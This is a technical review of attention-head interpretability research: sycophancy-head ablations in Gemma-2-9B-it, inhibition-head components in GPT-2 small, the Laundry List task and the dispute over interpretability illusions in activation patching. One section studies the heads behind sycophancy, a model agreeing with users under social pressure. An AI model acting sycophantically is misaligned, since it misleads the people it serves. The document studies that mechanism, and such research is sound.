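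| Task on the last item of a list | Sum of vectors | Direct vector | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 60% | 15% | 32% |
| Capitalise the word | 76% | 64% | 91% |
| English to French | 6% | 16% | 45% |

The sum did better than the direct vector on seven of eight tasks, though sometimes by only a few points or less. Todd and colleagues suggest that different parts of the vector may trigger separate mechanisms, one for choosing a word and one for transforming it. Those parts would then act as separate controls, but the experiment doesn't show that they occupy separate subspaces or come from different heads.

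### Joint ablations of sycophancy heads

The 2026 paper *Gotta Catch them all* ablated heads together in Google's chat model Gemma-2-9B-it, using 948 descriptions of social pressure. System prompts gave the model a persona that agrees in order to keep harmony, win approval or avoid conflict. The table shows the paper's ratios of the KL from ablating heads jointly to the sum of the KLs from ablating each head alone, with the ratios for ten heads beside those for six.

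| Heads ablated | Persona | Joint KL | Sum of single KLs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six | Harmony | 0.0057 | 0.0322 | 0.176 |
| Six | Approval | 0.0023 | 0.0138 | 0.169 |
| Six | Conflict avoidance | 0.0041 | 0.0170 | 0.239 |
| Ten | Harmony | 0.0696 | 0.0723 | 0.963 |
| Ten | Approval | 0.0519 | 0.0350 | 1.483 |
| Ten | Conflict avoidance | 0.0606 | 0.0479 | 1.267 |

The result for the top six heads makes it doubtful that the ratio of 0.963 for the top ten reflects near-perfect additivity. The paper doesn't list the heads in either group, but if the ten include the six, the four extra heads add 0.040 to the sum of single KLs under the harmony persona and 0.064 to the joint KL. The ratio is then close to 1 because a large shortfall among the six heads and an excess from the other four nearly cancel. Even together, the ten heads account for only 1.6% to 4.4% of the effect of ablating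 a full layer.

For the harmony persona, the paper also reports six pairs of heads. Three have ratios between 1.43 and 1.74, which it calls synergistic. The other three have ratios between 0.16 and 0.28, which it attributes to backup heads that can substitute for each other, but backups should make the joint effect larger than the sum. A ratio below 0.5 means that ablating the pair changes the output less than ablating the stronger head alone. Heads that push the logits in opposite directions would produce such a ratio, because the effects of removing them largely cancel.

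The ratios are also hard to interpret because KL is not linear in the logits. If two heads make small logit shifts of equal size and those shifts add exactly, the ratio is

joint KL / sum of single KLs ≈ 1 + cos θ

where θ is the angle between the shifts in the geometry that KL defines. It can take any value from 0 to 2, and all six reported pairs fall in that range. For ten heads the possible range is 0 to 10. Ratios far from 1 are therefore compatible with exact additivity in the logits, and a ratio near 1 doesn't establish it.

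The pair with the highest ratio, heads 22.9 and 22.3, may be an exception. The sum of their single KLs is 0.018 in the paper's pairwise results but only 0.015 in its results for single heads. With 0.015, the ratio would be about 2.1 rather than 1.74, which is slightly above the maximum that two additive shifts could produce.

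## Inhibition heads in GPT-2 small: several one-dimensional signals that steer attention together

In factual recall, most of the heads write towards the logits, where their contributions add linearly. The four inhibition heads of GPT-2 small (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) act a step earlier. On the indirect object task, all four change the name-movers' queries so that the name-movers attend less to the repeated name, which means their effect passes through a softmax. Merullo and colleagues searched the weights for the directions that carry this signal, then set the signal by hand to see what it controls. They concentrated on one name-mover, head 9.9, and report that the choice of name-mover made little difference.

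The main measure is the inhibition score, which is head 9.9's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". The score is 1 if all the attention goes to "Mary", −1 if all goes to "John", and 0 if the two names get equal shares. In the unmodified model it averages about 0.7.

### Splitting a head into rank-one components

Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard tool of linear algebra, rewrites a head's OV matrix, whose rank is at most 64, as a sum of 64 simpler matrices:

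W_O W_V = s₀ u₀ v₀ᵀ + s₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ + … + s₆₃ u₆₃ v₆₃ᵀ

The u's are 64 perpendicular directions of length 1, and so are the v's. The numbers s₀ to s₆₃, the singular values, run from largest to smallest. Each term is a component of rank one. Given a stream vector x, component k outputs

sₖ (vₖ · x) uₖ

so it measures how much of x lies along vₖ and writes a proportional amount along uₖ. Whatever the input, the output stays on one line. Merullo and colleagues label components by layer, head and rank, counting from zero, so 8.6.2 is the third-largest component of head 8.6.

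Every matrix can be decomposed this way, so splitting a head into 64 components that each write along one direction is not itself a discovery. The question is whether a later head responds to all 64 or mainly to one or two.

### The composition score

To answer it, Merullo and colleagues used the composition score, which Elhage and colleagues had introduced to measure how well a later head can read what an earlier head writes:

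CS(R, W) = ‖R W‖ / (‖R‖ · ‖W‖)

Here W is the earlier head's OV matrix and R is the matrix through which the later head reads. R is the later head's OV matrix for values, and its QK matrix for queries or keys, arranged to take its input from the corresponding side. The bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is zero if R maps every output of W to zero, and it rises as R responds more strongly to W's main output directions.

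Applied to whole heads in GPT-2 small, the score was too noisy to use. Pairs of heads that earlier circuit analysis had shown to interact did not reliably score above random pairs. An identity that Wang proves for the same score suggests a reason:

CS² = Σ pₖ qₗ cos²θₖₗ, summed over all pairs of a read direction k and a written direction l

where pₖ is the share of R's squared weight on its read direction k, qₗ is the share of W's squared weight on its written direction l, and θₖₗ is the angle between the two. The squared score is thus an average over all pairs of directions, and one good match can disappear in it.

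Suppose that both heads spread their weight evenly over 64 directions, that one written direction exactly matches one read direction, and that the rest are random. The whole pair scores 0.039, compared with 0.036 for random orientation, while the matching component on its own scores 0.125, more than three times the chance value. The whole-pair score is about 8 standard deviations above chance, but it would not stand out among trained heads, which are far from random. In GPT-2 small, Wang found that 61% of head pairs score significantly above chance for queries, by a median of 18 standard deviations, and 27% score significantly below, by a median of 7.

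Merullo and colleagues therefore computed the score for one component at a time. In that case sₖ and vₖ cancel out of the formula, leaving

CS = ‖R uₖ‖ / ‖R‖

which depends only on how strongly the later head responds to the direction uₖ. How much the earlier head writes in that direction, and on which texts, makes no difference. A high score therefore identifies only a possible channel.

With this change, component 8.6.2 scored 5 standard deviations above the average of head 8.6's components for the queries of head 9.9. Each of the other inhibition heads also had one dominant component (7.3.1, 7.9.6 and 8.10.1). None of the four is its head's largest component. The same method found two outliers in duplicate-token head 3.0, components 3.0.1 and 3.0.2, which the inhibition heads can read through their values.

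Not every connection between heads follows this pattern. Induction head 5.5 reads the output of previous-token head 4.11 through its keys, and Merullo and colleagues found no outlier among the components of that connection. The connection may be spread over many directions.

A search for other components that 9.9's queries can read found four more heads, of which 8.3 had the strongest connection. Deleting component 8.3.0 lowered the inhibition score by less than 0.01. In ordinary text, head 8.3 often attends to words that could plausibly come next, and in constructed sentences it attended to "pork" much more strongly from "eating" than from "drinking". Merullo and colleagues suggest that 8.3.0 directs 9.9 to relevant words. Adding 8.3.0's direction to the residual stream slightly raised 9.9's average attention to the words that 8.3 had attended to, but the effect was inconsistent across examples.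 So 9.9 can probably read signals with quite different functions through its queries, and the composition score does not distinguish between them.

### Deleting components

Merullo and colleagues tested whether the model uses the inhibition components by setting one singular value to zero, rebuilding the value and output matrices from the remaining components, and running the edited model on the indirect object task. Removing the highest-scoring component of a single head generally lowered the inhibition score by 7–14%, but editing head 7.3 alone had little effect.

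A drop of 7–14% is small for a component that supposedly carries a head's signal, but the other inhibition heads were still working during each deletion. Because 9.9's attention was already mostly on "Mary", the softmax can make each single deletion look small, so the separate drops can't be added to measure the components' combined importance.

Another experiment kept one component in each of the four heads and deleted the other 63.

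| Components kept in the four heads | Average inhibition score |
|---|---|
| All 64 | about 0.7 |
| The one with the highest composition score | about 0.3 |
| The one with the largest singular value | 0.04 |

The strongest component of each head contributes almost nothing here, so a component's size is evidently a poor guide to its function. The four components chosen by composition score preserve somewhat over 40% of the inhibition score, although they are only 4 of 256. But more than half of the score is lost, so it is too strong to say that one component carries each head's signal. SVD also forces a head's components to be perpendicular. If the signal lies along a direction that is not a singular vector, SVD splits it across several components, and deleting all but one would remove part of it.

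### Setting a component by hand

Deleting a component shows that it matters but not what it signals, so Merullo and colleagues replaced the whole output of an inhibition head with α · u, where u is the output direction of the head's main component and α is a number they chose between −200 and 200. This bypasses the head's own attention, so the head's output no longer depends on the prompt. They used 200 prompts, half with "Mary" first and half with "John" first.

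Scaling one component, 8.10.1, was enough to switch 9.9's attention from one name to the other. A negative setting turned attention away from the name that came first, and a positive setting turned it away from the name that came second. A negative setting therefore raised the inhibition score when "John" came first and lowered it when "Mary" came first. Random heads and other components of the inhibition heads did not have this effect.

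The component thus encodes a position in the order of names, with no information about which name is there. This agrees with what Wang and colleagues had found about the inhibition signal. It also implies that the keys at the two names differ consistently according to their order, since otherwise a fixed vector could not pick out "the first name" in any prompt. Merullo and colleagues compare the signal to a pointer into an indexed list.

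They also intervened further upstream, adding a mixture of components 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 to the residual stream at one of the two names, just before the inhibition heads. This changed which name head 9.9 avoided. The control components, 3.0.0 and 3.0.3, did not have this effect. In long sequences of random tokens, the 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 directions separated repeated tokens from unrepeated ones quite well.

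A knob is a direction, such as that of 8.10.1, whose strength an experimenter can change without altering the rest of the head's weights, and changing it shifts 9.9's attention predictably. This shows that the later head can respond to the direction, but not that the model relies on it for this task. For example, setting component 8.3.0 by hand also shifts the inhibition score, even though deleting it hardly matters on this task. Interventions on single directions may also work through a route the model doesn't normally use, so Merullo and colleagues ran additional patching tests to address this.

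### The Laundry List task

With only two names, one knob with a positive and a negative side is enough. To see what happens with more candidates, Merullo and colleagues built the Laundry List task. The first sentence of a prompt lists some objects to buy, and the second repeats all but one of them in a different order. The model has to supply the missing one:

"I will buy a plate, a pear and a pen. First, I will get the pen, the plate and then the" → "pear"

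The objects come from a set of 22, and there are 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20. Because the second sentence shuffles the list and words it differently, an induction head, which copies whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, can't solve the task alone. The inhibition heads are active here too and attend to the objects that have already been repeated. They behave similarly on ordinary web text, typically attending from a comma or an "and" to earlier items of a list.

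GPT-2 small does badly on long lists and tends to answer with the last item, whether or not it is correct. Larger models decline more slowly as lists get longer. Pythia-6.9b performs well up to about 10 objects, and Merullo and colleagues don't claim that scaling fails to solve the problem.

They first repeated the scaling experiment with a single component. This time, scaling it could not direct head 9.9's attention to every object. At most settings the head attended most to either the first or the last object, and the objects in between were not distinguished from one another, as if they shared one point on the line.

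They then set one component in each of three heads simultaneously, leaving out head 7.3 because it had mattered least. The paper's text lists the components as 7.9.6, 8.6.2 and 8.6.10, but the last is almost certainly a slip for 8.10.1. The three remaining heads are 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, and the list as printed takes two components from 8.6 and none from 8.10. The paper's scaling plots also show 8.6.10 as a control without the inhibition effect and 8.10.1 as an inhibition component.

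Merullo and colleagues set each component to every value from −100 to 100 in steps of 10, giving 21 settings per component and 9,261 combinations. For each combination, they ran the prompts of a given list length and recorded which object head 9.9 attended to most on average. The results formed an orderly three-dimensional map. In one region the head attended most to the first object, and in another to the last. Each object added to the list produced a new wedge between these two regions. At about 9 or 10 objects, the wedges were narrow and began to fragment.

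Finally, they used the map to improve the model's accuracy. For each prompt, they set the three components to values from the region of the map that corresponds to the correct object's position in the list. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% on lists of three objects. On lists of eight, it reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves on lists of four. The gains were smaller for the longest lists.

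The experimenters supplied the position of the correct object, which is most of the answer. The result therefore shows that signals along these three directions can steer 9.9's attention, and that doing so usually improves the output. It doesn't show how much of the original failure came from the inhibition signal, because GPT-2 small might also fail to identify the missing object, and the intervention would hide that failure too.

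### Why several knobs can select more items than one

The attention formula gives a simple explanation of why one component reaches only the ends of the list, though Merullo and colleagues do not derive it. The derivation below assumes that the keys and the normalisation factor stay fixed and that no other component responds to the change.

Let aᵢ be the strength with which head i writes along its direction uᵢ at the last token. As Wang's expansion of the attention score shows, the part that enters through the query is linear in what the earlier head writes. The score that 9.9 gives to item j is therefore

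scoreⱼ = sⱼ + Σᵢ aᵢ bᵢⱼ

where sⱼ is the item's score without the knobs, and bᵢⱼ is the amount by which one unit of knob i raises it. The numbers b₁ⱼ, b₂ⱼ and so on make up a vector bⱼ for each item, with one coordinate per knob.

Suppose all the sⱼ are equal and no two items have the same vector. Then some setting of the knobs gives item j the single highest score if and only if bⱼ is a corner of the convex hull of all the vectors. The convex hull is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every vector.

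If bⱼ is not a corner, it is a weighted average of the other items' vectors. At every setting, item j's score is then the same weighted average of their scores, so it can never exceed the highest of them. If bⱼ is a corner, a plane (or, with two knobs, a line) separates it from all the other vectors. Turning the knobs in the direction perpendicular to that plane, towards bⱼ, gives item j the highest score.

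With one control, the vectors lie on a line segment, which has only two corners, so only the items at those corners can receive the most attention. This is enough for the indirect object task, which only requires choosing between two names. In a list of three or more items, the items between the two extremes can't receive the most attention. If b rises or falls steadily along the list, the extremes are the first and last items, as in the single-component experiment.

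If three items have b = −1, 0 and 1, turning the knob up favours the third and turning it down favours the first. The middle item can at best tie with the other two, when the knob is at zero. Adding a second knob with b = 0, 1 and 0 places the three items at the corners of a triangle. The table gives the attention each item receives, calculated from the softmax formula.

| Knob 1 | Knob 2 | First item | Middle item | Last item |
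|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.000 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.965 | 0.018 |

A second head that writes along the first head's direction can sharpen the choice between first and last, but it can't make the middle item win. Its values of b would also be −1, 0 and 1, or some multiple of these, so the three points would still lie on one line. Heads that write along different directions can add new choices.

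The write directions don't have to be perpendicular. Suppose the second knob had b = −1, 0.2 and 1, almost the same as the first. The points would no longer lie exactly on a line, and setting the first knob to −10 and the second to 10 would give the items scores of 0, 2 and 0. The middle item wins by 2, but the heads have to write strong, nearly opposite signals to achieve this. With the earlier second knob (b = 0, 1 and 0), a setting of 2 gives the same lead. Separate control is therefore still possible when write directions overlap, but it requires stronger signals. The relevant angle is the one between the directions after 9.9's query matrix has transformed them, so two perpendicular writes would still act as one knob if 9.9 responded to both in the same way.

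### What the wedges and their fragments add

The same formula explains why the regions in the Laundry List map are wedges. Doubling every aᵢ doubles every difference between scores, so an item that leads at one setting still leads when we turn up all the knobs in proportion. The settings that select an item therefore form a cone starting at the origin, which appears as a wedge in the map.

It also shows why long lists are harder, although three knobs can in principle select among any number of items. Suppose that two knobs place the items at equal distances around a circle of radius 1. Every item is a corner, so each can win, but its lead over its nearest neighbour is

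A · (1 − cos(360°/N))

where N is the number of items and A is the overall strength of the setting. A lead of 2 requires a strength of 1.3 for 3 items, 10.5 for 10 items and 41 for 20. A third knob gives the items more room, but they still become crowded as the list grows.

Normalisation limits how far stronger writes can make up for crowding. Rescaling the stream at the last token multiplies every item's score by the same factor (ignoring a fixed bias term in the query), so it doesn't change which item scores highest, but it does limit the size of that item's lead. Once the signals make up most of the vector, strengthening them further hardly changes the normalised result. This would cause a gradual loss of precision, consistent with Merullo and colleagues' view that the inhibition channel has limited capacity.

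The formula does not explain the fragments, however. If each item's score is a linear function of the settings, the settings that select a given item form a single region without gaps, even if the sⱼ differ. On the longer lists the regions break into pieces, so at least one assumption fails there. The bⱼ may vary between prompts, since the map records an average over many prompts with different objects and wordings. Or components between the inhibition heads and 9.9 may respond to the change. Head 7.9 writes in the eighth of GPT-2 small's twelve layers and 9.9 reads in the tenth, which leaves two layers of MLPs and other heads in between.

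Equal starting scores are also an idealisation. If something other than the knob gives a middle item a higher starting score sⱼ than the other items, that item can still have the highest score when the knob is near zero. A one-knob model can then answer correctly with a middle item on some prompts.

### Whether the heads set their signals separately

The experiments establish that three directions from three heads give an experimenter finer control over 9.9 than one direction does. Whether GPT-2 small itself exercises that control is a further question, and the formula shows what it would take. Suppose that the heads' strengths always keep the same ratio, so that aᵢ = cᵢ · t for fixed numbers cᵢ and one quantity t that varies with the prompt. Then

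scoreⱼ = sⱼ + t · Σᵢ cᵢ bᵢⱼ

and each item is back to a single number on a line. However different their directions, heads that always rise and fall together are one knob.

On the indirect object task, the four inhibition heads may well change in fixed ratios to one another. They all get their information from the same groups of earlier heads, and they have to signal only one of two positions. Merullo and colleagues plotted the heads' main components on these prompts and found that activations for the two name positions fell on opposite sides of the origin. Nothing in this task requires the heads to change in different ratios. If they don't, their separate directions are four ways of writing the same bit, each of which head 9.9 can read.

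The Laundry List is a better place to look for separate settings, because a single ratio can't reach the middle of the list if the starting scores are equal. One could measure the strengths of the three components in the unmodified model and check whether they move into the different wedges as the position of the missing object changes. Merullo and colleagues think the model has learned to represent the space but can't move through it well enough by itself. Their accuracy results are consistent with this, because some settings improve the answer but the heads often don't produce them. If they are right, the model has somewhat fewer than the three controls that the heads give an experimenter.

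It is also unclear whether the wedges cover states that the model reaches by itself. The directions have length 1, so a setting of 100 adds a vector of length 100 to the residual stream. Comparing the settings with the strengths that the heads produce on ordinary text would show whether the model reaches such states.

### Pythia-160m and rotary position encodings

Merullo and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in Pythia-160m, a model of similar size from a different family. Using path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another, they found an inhibition head, 6.6, that influences a name-mover, 9.5. One component of 6.6, labeled 6.6.2, dominated the signal, and an induction head, 4.11, connected strongly to that component through its values.

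Pythia's released checkpoints span its training, so Merullo and colleagues could also transplant the fully trained component into earlier versions of the model. Adding it strengthened the inhibition signal, and subtracting it weakened the signal. They also measured how well 6.6.2 separated prompts that differ only in the order of the two names.

The evidence from Pythia-160m supports the claim that an inhibition signal can be one-dimensional in a model other than GPT-2 small. It covers only one inhibition head, so it is not evidence for several separate controls.

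The composition score is harder to apply to many newer models. In GPT-2, position enters only through the embedding, so a head's QK matrix is the same for every pair of positions. Pythia and many later models use rotary position encodings, which rotate the queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions. This adds a matrix to the attention score that changes with the distance between the two tokens, so there is no single QK matrix to put into the formula. Merullo and colleagues describe this as a limitation of their method for queries and keys. Value connections, such as the one from 4.11 to 6.6.2, are unaffected because the rotation does not change the OV matrix.

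Wang reports query and key scores for three Pythia models, but the QK matrix in that paper's formula leaves out the rotation, so the formula is exact only when a token attends to itself, where the distance is zero. Another option, which Merullo and colleagues mention but did not try, is to compare the earlier head's output with the query matrix or the key matrix alone.

### Later work on low-dimensional signals

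Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, took that option. They compare the 64-dimensional subspace that one head writes with the subspace that another head's query, key or value matrix reads:

PK = cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θ₆₄

The θ's are the principal angles between the two subspaces. θ₁ is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other, θ₂ is the smallest among the directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. PK is 64 for identical subspaces, 0 for perpendicular ones, and averages about 5.3 for random ones in GPT-2 small. A rotary encoding acts on the query's 64 numbers after the query matrix produces them, so it doesn't change the subspace that the query matrix reads from.

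In GPT-2 small, some of the largest overlaps for queries ran from inhibition head 8.10 to name-mover head 9.6 and backup heads 10.1 and 10.6. Yamagiwa and colleagues also tested how well ranking head pairs by overlap identifies heads with a recognised role in the indirect object task. For queries, PK scored 0.446, where 1 is perfect, and the composition score for whole heads scored 0.227. PK also did better on average in two other small models, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct.

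They argue that the composition score gives too much weight to a few directions with large singular values. Merullo and colleagues' version removes this weighting for the writing head, because the singular value of a single component cancels out, but keeps it for the reading head. PK removes the weighting for both heads, but it treats all 64 directions alike. One exact match between two otherwise random subspaces would raise PK only from about 5.3 to about 6.2, so PK could easily miss a connection through a single component.

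Other papers apply SVD to the reading side. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) decomposes the QK matrix and reports that in GPT-2 some singular vectors correlate with features of words that matter for the indirect object task. The paper's explanation is that a head often tests for a pair of matching low-dimensional signals, one at each of the two positions, and that training aligns some of the singular vectors with those signals. It adds that some heads' functions don't fit this description. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses the same decomposition to investigate which earlier component supplied a signal on a particular prompt, which is possible because the stream is a sum of earlier outputs.

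A pointer-like mechanism also appears in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), which studies how models track the beliefs of characters in a story. In its account, the model retrieves a payload when a pointer at the current position matches an address at an earlier one. The paper identified low-dimensional subspaces that carry this information, then measured how strongly each head's query matrix responds to them. The strongest responses were in later layers. This resembles head 9.9 reading an inhibition signal, but the measurement covers only the heads that read the pointer, so it leaves open whether several earlier heads write separate parts of it.

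Yamagiwa and colleagues compared weight matrices of the same kind across heads, such as one head's output matrix with another's. On average, a pair of heads from the same class overlapped more than a pair not from that class about 81% of the time. They conclude that heads in one class handle similar information in the residual stream, which is evidence against such heads using entirely separate subspaces. But the 81% is an average over query, key, value and output matrices and over several classes, so it doesn't isolate what the inhibition heads write. Two 64-dimensional subspaces can also overlap considerably while the single directions that 9.9 reads from them differ. The Laundry List map is evidence that these directions do differ, because three controls acting along one line could not have produced a wedge for each item. Measuring the angles between the directions of 7.9.6, 8.6.2 and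 8.10.1 after 9.9's query matrix has acted on them would show how far they differ.

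## A direction that changed the output through an unused route

Merullo and colleagues set directions by hand and saw head 9.9's attention move between the names. This kind of intervention can work even if the model does not use the direction for the task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explained how this can happen and found a case in GPT-2 small. Their objection applies to any claim whose only evidence is that changing a subspace changed the behaviour.

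### How one direction can join two unrelated ones

Patching a direction replaces one coordinate of a vector and leaves everything perpendicular to it alone. If a is the vector in the current run, a′ is its value on another prompt, and v is a direction of length 1, the patched vector is

a + (v · a′ − v · a) v

The patch can change the output only if a and a′ differ along v, and only if later computation responds to movement along v. A single direction can meet these two conditions through different parts of itself:

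- A disconnected part varies with the feature of interest, but nothing later responds to it.
- A dormant part would change the output if it moved, but it hardly varies between the prompts.

In the simplest example, a component holds two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the output equals x₂. On one prompt the component holds (1, 0) and on another (−1, 0), so x₁ distinguishes the prompts, but the output is 0 on both. Now patch from the second prompt into the first along v = (1, 1)/√2. The first vector's coordinate along v is 1/√2 and the second's is −1/√2, a difference of −√2, so the patched vector is

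(1, 0) − √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, −1)

The output changes from 0 to −1, a value that neither prompt produces. The patch has turned variation in x₁, which does not affect the output, into variation in x₂. Replacing the whole vector would give (−1, 0) and leave the output at 0.

Patching along the perpendicular direction, (1, −1)/√2, gives (0, 1) and an output of +1. Because the reader is linear, the two effects add up to the effect of the whole patch, which is zero. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, in general, the effects of patching perpendicular parts sum to first order to the effect of patching the whole state. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only when the rest changes the output in the opposite direction.

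### The MLP direction in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for such a direction in the MLP of layer 8, which sits between the inhibition heads and the name-movers. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP to the indirect object task. Each pair of prompts differed only in the order of the first two names, such as "Mary and John … John gave" and "John and Mary … John gave". The right answer to both is "Mary", but the inhibition signal must point to a different position in each. Patching that signal from one prompt into the other should therefore make the model answer "John".

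They found candidate directions with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction by gradient descent so that patching it changes the output as intended. They trained one direction in the MLP's 3,072 internal activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. The test prompts used a sentence template, names, objects and places that did not appear in training. They also computed a third direction, without training it on the output, by averaging the gradient of the name-movers' preference for one name over the other with respect to the residual stream.

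Their main measure is the fractional logit difference decrease, or FLDD:

FLDD = 1 − (logit difference after the patch) / (logit difference before it)

An FLDD of 0% means no change, 100% means the two names are tied, and anything above 100% means the wrong name leads. A negative value means the patch helped the right name. The second measure, interchange accuracy, is the share of patches after which the model predicts the wrong name.

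| What the patch replaces | FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that name-mover queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Gradient direction | 111.5% | 45.1% |

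Patching along the MLP direction seldom flips the answer, but it removes almost half of the logit difference, while patching the whole MLP shifts the output slightly toward the correct name. The MLP's output matrix reduces 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on anything later. The trained direction has a disconnected part of length 0.65 in those dimensions and a part of length 0.75 outside them. This is close to the equal split that Makelov and colleagues prove to be the most effective mixture of a disconnected and a dormant part. The disconnected part also separates the two name orders much better than the other part, and removing it takes away most of the effect.

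The result also holds for subspaces with more than one dimension. Patching a trained 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP gave an FLDD of 62%. Makelov and colleagues then split each of its basis vectors into a disconnected part and a remainder, and patched the 200-dimensional subspace that these parts span. Each part now took its own value from the other prompt, so variation in one could no longer change the other, and the FLDD fell to 17%. In the residual stream, the same procedure raised the FLDD from 190% to 200%.

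They also trained a direction on an MLP with random weights, scaled to give outputs of the usual size. They kept the real MLP in place and added to its output only the change that the patch caused in the random MLP. This reduced the logit difference even more than the original MLP direction did, so the effect depends more on the MLP's position than on what it has learned. An MLP at that position receives the inhibition signal from the residual stream, and its output can reach the direction that the name-movers read.

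### The direction that the inhibition heads write

The trained residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect when Makelov and colleagues remove the part of it that the name-movers' queries can't read. Its cosine similarity with the gradient direction, to which the name-movers' attention is most sensitive, is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random pairs. To see which components write to the trained direction, they took its dot product with the output of every head and MLP. Only the inhibition heads' values differed between the two name orders. Variation along this direction thus comes from the heads that supposedly send the signal, and the heads that supposedly receive it respond to the same direction.

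This doesn't show that the inhibition heads share a write direction. Suppose that four heads write along four perpendicular directions u₁ to u₄, each with strength a for one name order and −a for the other. The total difference between the prompts is

2a · (u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄)

which is itself a single direction. Patching that direction transfers the signals of all four heads at once, and each head's output has a nonzero dot product with it. Because the heads move together, one direction is enough for the experiment whether they write along the same line or along four different ones.

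### The dispute over the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that such directions exist but regard them as facts about distributed representations. Geiger, who helped develop DAS, also co-authored the conference version of the paper that the reply criticises.

One argument concerns a toy network from Makelov and colleagues. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The third hidden value carries the signal, the first is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant. Patching from another input x′ makes the network output x′, whether the patch is along the third value's direction, (0, 0, 1), or the supposedly illusory direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2. Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1), which left (0, 0.4, 0.2).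 Patching with this vector kept only 20% of the effect, so the correct direction seemed to fail the test.

The 20% figure depends on leaving the vector at its shortened length. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling it to length 1, as the original code did, would make the loss even larger, but under the patching formula the rescaled direction keeps its whole effect. The test still fails in this network, because the illusory direction also keeps its whole effect. The output depends on only one direction of the hidden layer, so both candidates reduce to that direction once their disconnected parts are removed.

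In GPT-2 small, unlike in the toy network, the real signal bypasses the MLP through the residual stream, as if the third value lay outside the vector that the experimenter patches. Without that value, the toy network becomes a version of the two-number example, and the illusory direction no longer has any effect in the test. The argument from the toy network therefore does little to weaken the GPT-2 result.

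Makelov and colleagues concede that if one describes the toy network's hidden layer with rotated axes, the illusory direction becomes the one that carries the signal, and the other two axes become a disconnected and dormant pair. Their interpretation therefore assumes that heads and MLPs are meaningful units, since such a rotation in GPT-2 would mix them together. They also concede that the MLP could contain two subspaces that the model uses but whose contributions cancel. They think this is unlikely, partly because the same effect should appear in almost any MLP between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all of those MLPs took part. A claim about what a particular head writes already assumes a boundary between components, so the objection matters whatever one calls the effect.

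The two groups also disagree about how to interpret the scores. Wu and colleagues read an interchange accuracy of 4% as a failure to find any structure. They point out that a patch that lowers the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 has an FLDD of about 50%, although the behaviour barely changes. However, the logit difference in that example falls by only 0.01, whereas the MLP patch lowers it by roughly 1.5 from an average of about 3.3 on Makelov and colleagues' test prompts. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that four heads supply the position signal, so a single contributor can matter without flipping the answer.

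Wu and colleagues then trained directions at other places in GPT-2 small. Interchange accuracy was about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8, 48% in that layer's combined attention output and 0% in each of its individual heads. Heads 8.6 and 8.10 together gave less than 20%, although leaving out either one caused the largest drops. Wu and colleagues conclude that the position signal is spread across many heads. But a contribution affects accuracy only if it is large enough to flip the answer, so these figures don't show that a single head carries no signal or that the heads' effects interact. A direction trained across more heads can also exploit more irrelevant variation, which is Makelov and colleagues' original concern.

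### Scores for the inhibition subspaces

Merullo and colleagues used the same two measures to answer the objection. Patching their weight-derived inhibition subspaces between minimally different prompts gave an FLDD of 97.5% and an interchange accuracy of 35%. The baseline scored −8% and 0%, and a vector they describe as directly optimised for the task scored 111.5% and 45.1%.

Both comparisons need correcting. The −8% comes from patching the whole MLP, whereas the illusory direction inside it scored 46.7% and 4.2%. The 111.5% is the score for the gradient direction, and the direction that Makelov and colleagues optimised for its effect on the output scored 140.7% and 74.8%. The inhibition subspaces still have about twice the FLDD of the illusory direction and about four-fifths that of the whole residual stream, though the papers used different prompts.

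A high score alone cannot rule out the illusion, because an illusory direction also scores well, but through the wrong route. The way Merullo and colleagues found their subspaces is better evidence against it. They selected directions that head 9.9's queries respond to, and the heads' activations along those directions differ with the position of the repeated name. The activations therefore vary along the same directions that influence 9.9.

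A higher score also doesn't make a trained direction a better account of the model. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a DAS direction in the last state before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on a movie-review task. Patching it changed the answer's log odds three times as much as replacing the entire input did. Across fourteen models, most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the full effect instead of rewarding larger changes. Makelov and colleagues also trained for a larger change, which may be why their residual-stream direction scores higher (140.7%) than the whole stream (123.6%). Merullo and colleagues did not select their directions by their effect on the output, so their method did not favor directions that overshoot.

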